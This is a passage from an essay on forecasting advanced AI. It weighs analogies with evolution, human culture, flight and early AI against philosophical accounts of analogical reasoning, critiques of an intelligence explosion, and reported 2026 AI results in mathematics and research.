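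Another reply is that human achievements came mostly from culture. Hanson, who debated the causes and speed of such transitions with Yudkowsky in late 2008, and others favour the view that human brains only had to become good enough at learning from each other. Discoveries then accumulated over thousands of generations, and no individual brain accounts for the Moon landing. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Genes do not record what an animal learns during its life, so without teaching, each generation has to start again. Culture removed that obstacle for humans, but AI training never had it, since developers can copy a trained model and continue from there.

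If this is right, the difference between people and chimpanzees exaggerates the value of a better brain, and we should not expect a machine with a still better brain to make another leap as large. Yudkowsky answers that people needed both culture and better brains. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly into each other's heads would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suspects that people have only just begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, because they communicate slowly and spend decades in education, while an AI could copy a skill exactly. But he concedes that going from no sharing to a little may bring a larger gain than all later improvements in sharing.

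The cultural explanation is therefore a good objection to the inference from brain size, but it gives little reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. Language models begin with a large part of human culture in their training text, and thousands of copies could pass discoveries to each other. Hanson himself expected dramatic change from software copies of human brains, with an economy that doubled every month or year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether more minds or better minds would matter most. Large numbers do not always make up for individual ability, as when Kasparov won a chess match against the rest of the world.

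### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement will then produce a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence because few things grow this way for long.

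Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved less than one. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first, which leaves even a cleverer angler with the fish that are harder to catch.

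He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Improving hardware means mining materials and building factories, which take time however quickly an AI thinks. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, and chip plants cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky had noticed that most laboratories close at night. If slow equipment limited their progress, they would run around the clock, as particle accelerators do. This suggests that faster thinkers would speed up most research at first, but the equipment could soon become the bottleneck.

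Thorstad's objections to Chalmers's example of Turing are especially effective. The example is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that intelligence and design ability are different.

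He then turns to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which models self-improvement with the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that a system's capability doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly as in Moore's law. Recalcitrance is then proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system supplies effort in proportion to I, its intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is hyperbolic growth.

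Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, since sustaining it took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also does not think that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

These corrections undermine Bostrom's evidence without ruling out acceleration. There were about 21 Moore's law doublings between 1971 and 2014, and each took about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would let developers run twice as many of them, much more than the 14 percent increase needed. Doublings would speed up until something else ran short, even if no individual system became more intelligent. Thorstad's argument therefore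 depends heavily on bottlenecks and physical limits, because the measured fall in research productivity is too small to prevent acceleration by itself.

His remaining argument is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a survey that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But whether growth looks linear depends on the scale, as Chalmers warned. The Elo ratings that chess and Go players use are logarithmic, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. So a program that gains points at a steady rate improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially.

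Progress since Thorstad wrote has been faster than his examples suggest. AI chips have kept improving quickly for their price, and the efficiency of algorithms has grown at least threefold a year. However, spending on training has also risen 3.5-fold a year, so developers have not shown that AI can sustain this growth by improving itself. Thorstad's criticism of the evidence for an intelligence explosion is still sound, but superintelligence does not require one. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes slightly beyond present knowledge. A long series of modest advances could also leave people far behind.

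### Superhuman results in mathematics and AI research

In 2026, direct evidence of AI abilities above the human level extended well beyond games such as chess and Go. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used in most neural network calculations. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. The ordinary method takes about n³, and decades of human work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, and outside researchers have since found their own proof that the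 method works. The November paper proves that no method can have a lower exponent, although many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

These proofs are much better evidence than an analogy with apes that it is possible to be better at mathematics than the best humans. They don't show whether the AI had deeper insight or just tried more ideas and remembered more of the literature, but Chalmers measures intelligence by what a system can do, and by that standard the difference hardly matters. The matrix result also supports Thorstad's point about ponds and anglers, because even a superintelligence cannot get the exponent below 9/4, although it might find methods with the same exponent that are faster in practice.

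Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for machines. Yudkowsky used it in 2013 as his example of a subject limited only by how fast researchers think, and contrasted it with particle physics, where researchers have to wait for expensive accelerators. A computer can also check a formal proof, so an AI can practise on problems without a human teacher. Superintelligence would also have to include tasks such as negotiating a treaty or running a company, where feedback is slower and harder to interpret.

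Evidence about AI research bears more directly than the analogy with evolution on whether machines can design better machines. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it grew roughly tenfold in ten months, from about a quarter of that of the best human attempts.

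Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about design ability, which includes choosing experiments, and the model did better than the experts on these tasks. But people were improving the models throughout this period, so the trend does not measure what AI can contribute to its own improvement. To test the thesis, researchers would have to hold human effort and computing power fixed and see whether each generation of AI improves the next by as much as the last one did.

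## When an analogy is good evidence

Experiments such as TasteVal can measure only what existing AI does. To judge machines that nobody has built, people still have to compare them with something familiar, and some comparisons deserve much more trust than others. Philosophers of science have studied why, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

### Why counting similarities does not work

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The conclusion is that, because the two share some features, the target probably also has some further feature of the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives examples where counting the similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. For instance, "has the same colour as" and "has the same length as" follow the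 same logical rules, but the fact that swans of one colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of one length to do so.

Extra similarities can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might also exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold makes life less likely.

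In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The source and the target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument extends to the target. The target must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

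Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks Hesse's conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and a sulphurous smell. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but the argument was still good enough to justify an experiment.

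Bartha's account requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be inferred, and no known difference that would break this connection in the target. The connection is often causal, but it can also be a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Which differences matter depends on the conclusion, so the same comparison can be good evidence for one claim and no evidence for another.

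Bartha also distinguishes between showing that an idea is worth testing and showing how probable it is. In 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical force on objects inside it, just as a hollow shell of matter exerts no gravity there. He suggested that electrical force, like gravity, weakens with the square of distance. The analogy made this idea worth testing but did not give it a probability, and Bartha warns that it is difficult to translate one kind of support into the other. Forecasters make this translation whenever they turn a biological comparison into a percentage. Cotra's 10 percent weight for the evolution anchor, for instance, is a personal judgment, not a number determined by the analogy.

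### Birds, engines and aeroplanes

Moravec's comparison between AI and flight contains several claims, but not all of them meet this standard. The claim that flying animals showed flight to be possible does meet it. Wings hold an animal up by pushing air downwards, and wooden and metal wings work the same way, so the difference in materials does not matter.

Flying animals are also better evidence about how hard flight is to evolve than humans are about how hard intelligence is to evolve. People could have evolved on a planet without birds, so the selection effect that weakens inferences from our existence does not apply. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas only one living species has human-level intelligence.

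Moravec also claimed that power mattered more than theory. In his 1976 essay, he wrote that flight without enough power for the aircraft's weight is "heartbreakingly difficult", but that with enough power even a shingle will fly. He concluded that designers should build inefficient aeroplanes first and refine the aerodynamics later. Power relative to weight does affect whether an aircraft can fly, because the engine has to overcome drag and its own weight adds to the lift that the wings must produce.

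But the history of flight supports only part of this claim. Moravec's example of inadequate power was Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft, but one of these, an unpiloted model, flew about a kilometre in 1896. Langley's full-sized machine of 1903 had a 52-horsepower petrol engine, with nearly four times as much power for its weight as the Wright brothers' 12-horsepower engine. The machine crashed into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had spent years testing gliders and wing shapes and learning how to keep an aircraft balanced. Flight required sufficient power, but the Wrights succeeded with less of it than Langley had because they knew more about flying.

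Good design can also make up for a lack of power. Moravec's other example of a heartbreaking problem was human-powered flight, but three years after his essay, a cyclist pedalled the *Gossamer Albatross* across the English Channel.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* applies the comparison to neural networks. A character called Shorty argues that the key variables for flight are an engine's power and weight, and that those for AI are a network's size and training time. Once developers can train a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, Shorty expects them to work out the remaining details within a few years.

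This argument needs a reason to think that computation does for intelligence what power does for flight. Moravec's reason in 1976 was that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, called this "simply false". If McCarthy was right, a faster computer in 1976 was like a powerful engine without a wing. Researchers have since measured how neural networks improve with size and training, which partly supports the link between computation and intelligence and makes the analogy better evidence now than it was then. But the analogy still gives no reason why the size of a human brain and the training in a human lifetime should be the right amounts. Nobody can calculate what human-level AI needs in the way an aircraft designer can calculate the power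 an aeroplane needs from measurements of lift and drag.

No one could have predicted from flying animals when people would fly, because the animals provided the same evidence in 1800 as in 1900. Detailed knowledge of flight did not help much either. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

The history of flight also does not show that engineers must copy nature's method. Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, although the Wrights balanced theirs by twisting its wings, as they had seen birds do. McCarthy made the same point about brains. Evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer could choose, so animals' use of neurons to think does not show that machines must use something similar. Copying can still be worthwhile. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues write in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* that engineers have built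 on useful features of animal flight, but that aircraft designers have yet to reproduce many of its key characteristics.

### Whether aircraft are better than animals

Moravec wrote that people far surpassed biological flight within a few decades. That is true of speed and carrying capacity, but less clear for efficiency. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines, as part of a project on how engineers perform against evolution. It uses two measures of efficiency: the distance a flyer travels per unit of energy, and that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, which accounts for how much large aircraft carry. The table gives average estimates for some of the flyers.

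| Flyer | Metres per kilojoule | Kilogram-metres per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 350,000 | 0.21 |
| Wandering albatross | 240 | 2.2 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.13 | 0.042 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.0021 | 0.61 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, an unpiloted solar aircraft | 1,490 | 112 |

The butterfly is by far the most efficient on distance alone, but mainly because it weighs so little. When AI Impacts first published the comparison, animals also did better on the measure that includes mass, with the albatross two to eight times as efficient as the Boeing. In 2022 the group added the Zephyr, which then appeared to be fifty times as efficient as the albatross.

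A little physics shows that this reversal is not real. An aircraft in level flight needs at least enough energy to overcome drag, so

mass × distance / energy ≤ (lift / drag) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A score of 112 would require the Zephyr's wings to produce about 1,100 times as much lift as drag, while the best gliders manage around 70. AI Impacts mentions that its scores leave out the energy that the Zephyr gains from sunlight, and this must be most of what the aircraft uses. With a believable lift-to-drag ratio of 30, the Zephyr would score at most about 3, much like the albatross at its best. The albatross gets help too, since its score leaves out the energy it takes from the wind.

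AI Impacts calls the comparison weak evidence because it covers few examples, and neither evolution nor engineers optimized any of them purely for these measures. For example, an albatross also has to feed and breed, and a Boeing also has to carry passengers quickly.

Cotra used a broader comparison by Paul Christiano to predict how AI might compare with brains. Christiano found that human devices tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and that the gap in manufacturing is even wider. Cotra thought running a brain was more like using a device and a lifetime's learning was more like making one. This was one reason she raised the lifetime anchor so much.

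By Bartha's standard, the comparison needs a reason why a gap found in other technologies should also apply to minds. Such a reason might be that engineers in every field search less thoroughly than evolution did. But much of the gap in manufacturing exists because living tissue assembles itself from food while factories need mines, machines and workers, and training a network involves no comparable difference. The gap also changes over time, because engineers improve their designs much faster than evolution does. Repeating the comparison for 1950 and 2000 would show whether different technologies lagged behind nature by similar amounts. Without such a test, the comparison shows only that human designs are often worse than natural ones, which is a reason to widen the range of estimates but not to adopt a particular multiplier.

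### A monkey in a tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, said that seeing each new program as a step towards human-level intelligence was like crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards the Moon. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this the first-step fallacy, because people who commit it assume that the last step is of the same kind as the first.

The analogy is a good warning that progress by some measure need not lead to the goal. But it is evidence that AI will fail only if something in AI corresponds to the top of the tree. Dreyfus proposed such a limit, arguing that human intelligence depends on bodily skills and a sense of what is relevant, and that programmers can't write down either as explicit rules. This was a strong objection to the programs of the 1960s, which mostly followed such rules. It applies much less directly to neural networks,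 which learn from examples and have acquired a good deal of this sense of relevance without bodies.

Another reply disputes Dreyfus's claim that AI projects typically succeeded early and then stagnated. The mathematician Seymour Papert attacked this claim in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which also has a section on chess. Dreyfus had scorned chess programs, and he lost a game to one in 1967. But continued progress cannot completely answer the analogy, because a monkey climbing a very tall tree also makes steady progress for a long time.

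Rockets provide a better answer. In 1926 the engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres, less than a monkey could climb in many trees. It was still progress towards the Moon because the same principle, with more fuel and more stages, keeps working outside the atmosphere. Refuting Dreyfus therefore requires evidence that a method will keep working at a larger scale, not just high scores so far. Neural networks have improved fairly predictably over many orders of magnitude of training compute, which is evidence of this kind, though it does not show how much further they have to go.

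### Evolution, childhood or neither

A forecaster who draws conclusions about AI from biology has to decide which biological process corresponds to training a model. The choice makes a difference of about seventeen orders of magnitude in Cotra's unadjusted figures. Epoch AI illustrates the gap with a diagram of the tree of life. The evolution anchor covers every branch with neurons. The lifetime anchor covers part of the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, which is far too small to see on the diagram.

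Training resembles each process in some ways:

| | Evolution | A person's lifetime | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections in the brain | Connections in the network |
| Starting point | Very simple nervous systems | A brain with inherited structure | Mostly random connections |
| Source of the changes | Differences in reproduction | Experience | Examples and rewards |
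| What the next round can keep | Genes | Some knowledge, through culture | Data, methods and trained networks |

Training a neural network resembles evolution because the network starts out random and has to acquire whatever babies inherit. But the network changes more like a person learning, since each experience adjusts a single network directly. Neither process is a close match for estimating compute, and the true requirement could lie anywhere between the two estimates or outside that range.

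In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is the wrong comparison for another question, whether AI abilities will jump suddenly. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities start to grow much faster than they had through training, as human abilities did once civilization began. Pope shares the view that culture caused the human jump.

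Pope supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it.

AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computation into one large training run rather than dividing it among millions of small models that they then delete. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth or less of its computation. Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, evolution is no evidence about how quickly AI will improve.

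Pope illustrates this with an imaginary car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other car makers worry until they discover that "insane space clowns" run the company and use landmines as hubcaps. EVO-Inc.'s record is therefore not evidence that ordinary cars will explode. In Bartha's terms, Pope has found the connection in the source and a difference that stops it from applying to other cars.

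The principle is sound, but it requires near certainty about the cause, and Pope's account of the human jump is incomplete. His calculation equates the progress from one adjustment in a brain with that from one generation of natural selection, but nobody has shown that they are equal. Early humans' stone hand axes changed remarkably little over about a million years, although the makers must have learned the technique from each other. This fits Yudkowsky's view that people needed better brains as well as culture. If he is right, a modest improvement in a learner can sometimes have very large effects, which is relevant to AI.

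The history of human abilities is at least slight evidence against gradual progress in AI, because if those abilities had instead grown slowly and steadily for millions of years, people who expect gradual progress would reasonably have cited that history. Someone who is 80 percent confident in Pope's explanation should discount the analogy heavily but not ignore it.

Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, either by contributing to AI research or by gathering its own training data. Both processes resemble culture, because the results of one round of learning feed into the next. He expects a smaller jump than the one humans made, because neither process would suddenly introduce a way of learning many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. His argument about the size of the jump is reasonable, but it depends on how AI research works, which researchers can examine without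 mentioning evolution.

### Choosing the comparison class

A forecaster can collect many past cases and see how they turned out instead of relying on a single analogy, but it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Someone who extrapolates from Hanson's growth modes would expect the next big change to make the economy double in about two weeks. Someone who compares AI with electricity would expect much slower growth, since American income per person grew by only about 2 percent a year in the century when electricity spread.

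Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this choice in November 2008. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are a good guide when the same causes produce the new case, as when students estimate how long their next assignment will take. He thought a self-improving AI would involve new causes, so earlier growth rates would be a poor guide and forecasters would have to reason from the causes themselves. He called this view "weak" because he thought it could support only qualitative conclusions, such as that progress would be fast, not precise dates.

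Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that both methods rely on abstractions, descriptions that keep some details and leave out others. To calculate how hard a hammer strikes, one needs its length and the mass of its head but can ignore most other features. For AI, Hanson preferred abstractions that scholars had already found useful elsewhere, especially in the study of economic growth and innovation.

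In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky asked why abstractions drawn from earlier cases should fit a new one. When life began, no earlier event was similar enough to predict its effects. But atoms behaved as they always had, so someone could in principle have predicted life from their behaviour.

Both identify a real danger. Anyone can invent a plausible mechanism for a future technology, and Hanson's preference for tested ideas guards against this. But cases can share a label without sharing a cause, and testing an idea in economics does not show that it applies to self-improving software. Because the disagreement is hard to settle by argument alone, it helps to check whether an abstraction has predicted cases that its author did not use to construct it. Hanson's preferred growth model did poorly on such a test because it underestimated twentieth-century growth.

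Past predictions about AI form another comparison class. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied them in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 257 predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had assembled. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year so that they could compare predictions expressed in very different ways.

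The predicted dates varied widely, and more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, and found no support for it. They were not surprised that experts did badly, because people develop good judgment mainly on tasks that give quick feedback, and predicting when human-level AI will arrive does not.

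Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that the data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how each prediction was made. Their study is therefore not evidence that expertise is useless for forecasting AI.

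The remaining findings are a good reason to distrust a predicted date given without an argument. They are weaker evidence against any particular forecast, because the collection mixes guesses in interviews with detailed calculations. It also includes only predictions that somebody thought worth recording, which may be bolder than most. Nor does a long series of failures show that the next prediction will fail, since every prediction of human flight before the first success was wrong.

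### When a causal model should take over

Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in subjects they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. An analogy should therefore matter less as knowledge improves. Priestley's comparison of electric force with gravity suggested what to measure, but nobody has needed it as evidence since 1785, when the physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured the force between electric charges directly.

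Keeping an analogy too long can be harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They searched the colours of that light for the regular patterns a vibrating fork would produce, but quantum theory later explained the colours in an entirely different way. Similarly, an AI researcher convinced that training must repeat evolution may look for computation comparable to that in worms' nervous systems when the performance of existing models would be more informative.

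A causal model should replace an analogy once people have measured the model's main connections in the target itself, and preferably after it has predicted something new. A formula alone is not enough. Cotra's calculation, for example, has the form of a causal model and relies partly on experiments, but much of its answer still comes from an analogy with the brain. Even the measured parts need regular updating, because she underestimated algorithmic progress.

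Forecasters can replace analogies with direct evidence one question at a time. They can run experiments to find out whether AI can speed up AI research, so they have little need for comparisons with chimpanzees. They can read machines' proofs to find out whether machines can surpass the best mathematicians. But no experiment has measured how much computation it takes to train a system that matches people at everything, so the brain and evolution are still among the few guides to that question.
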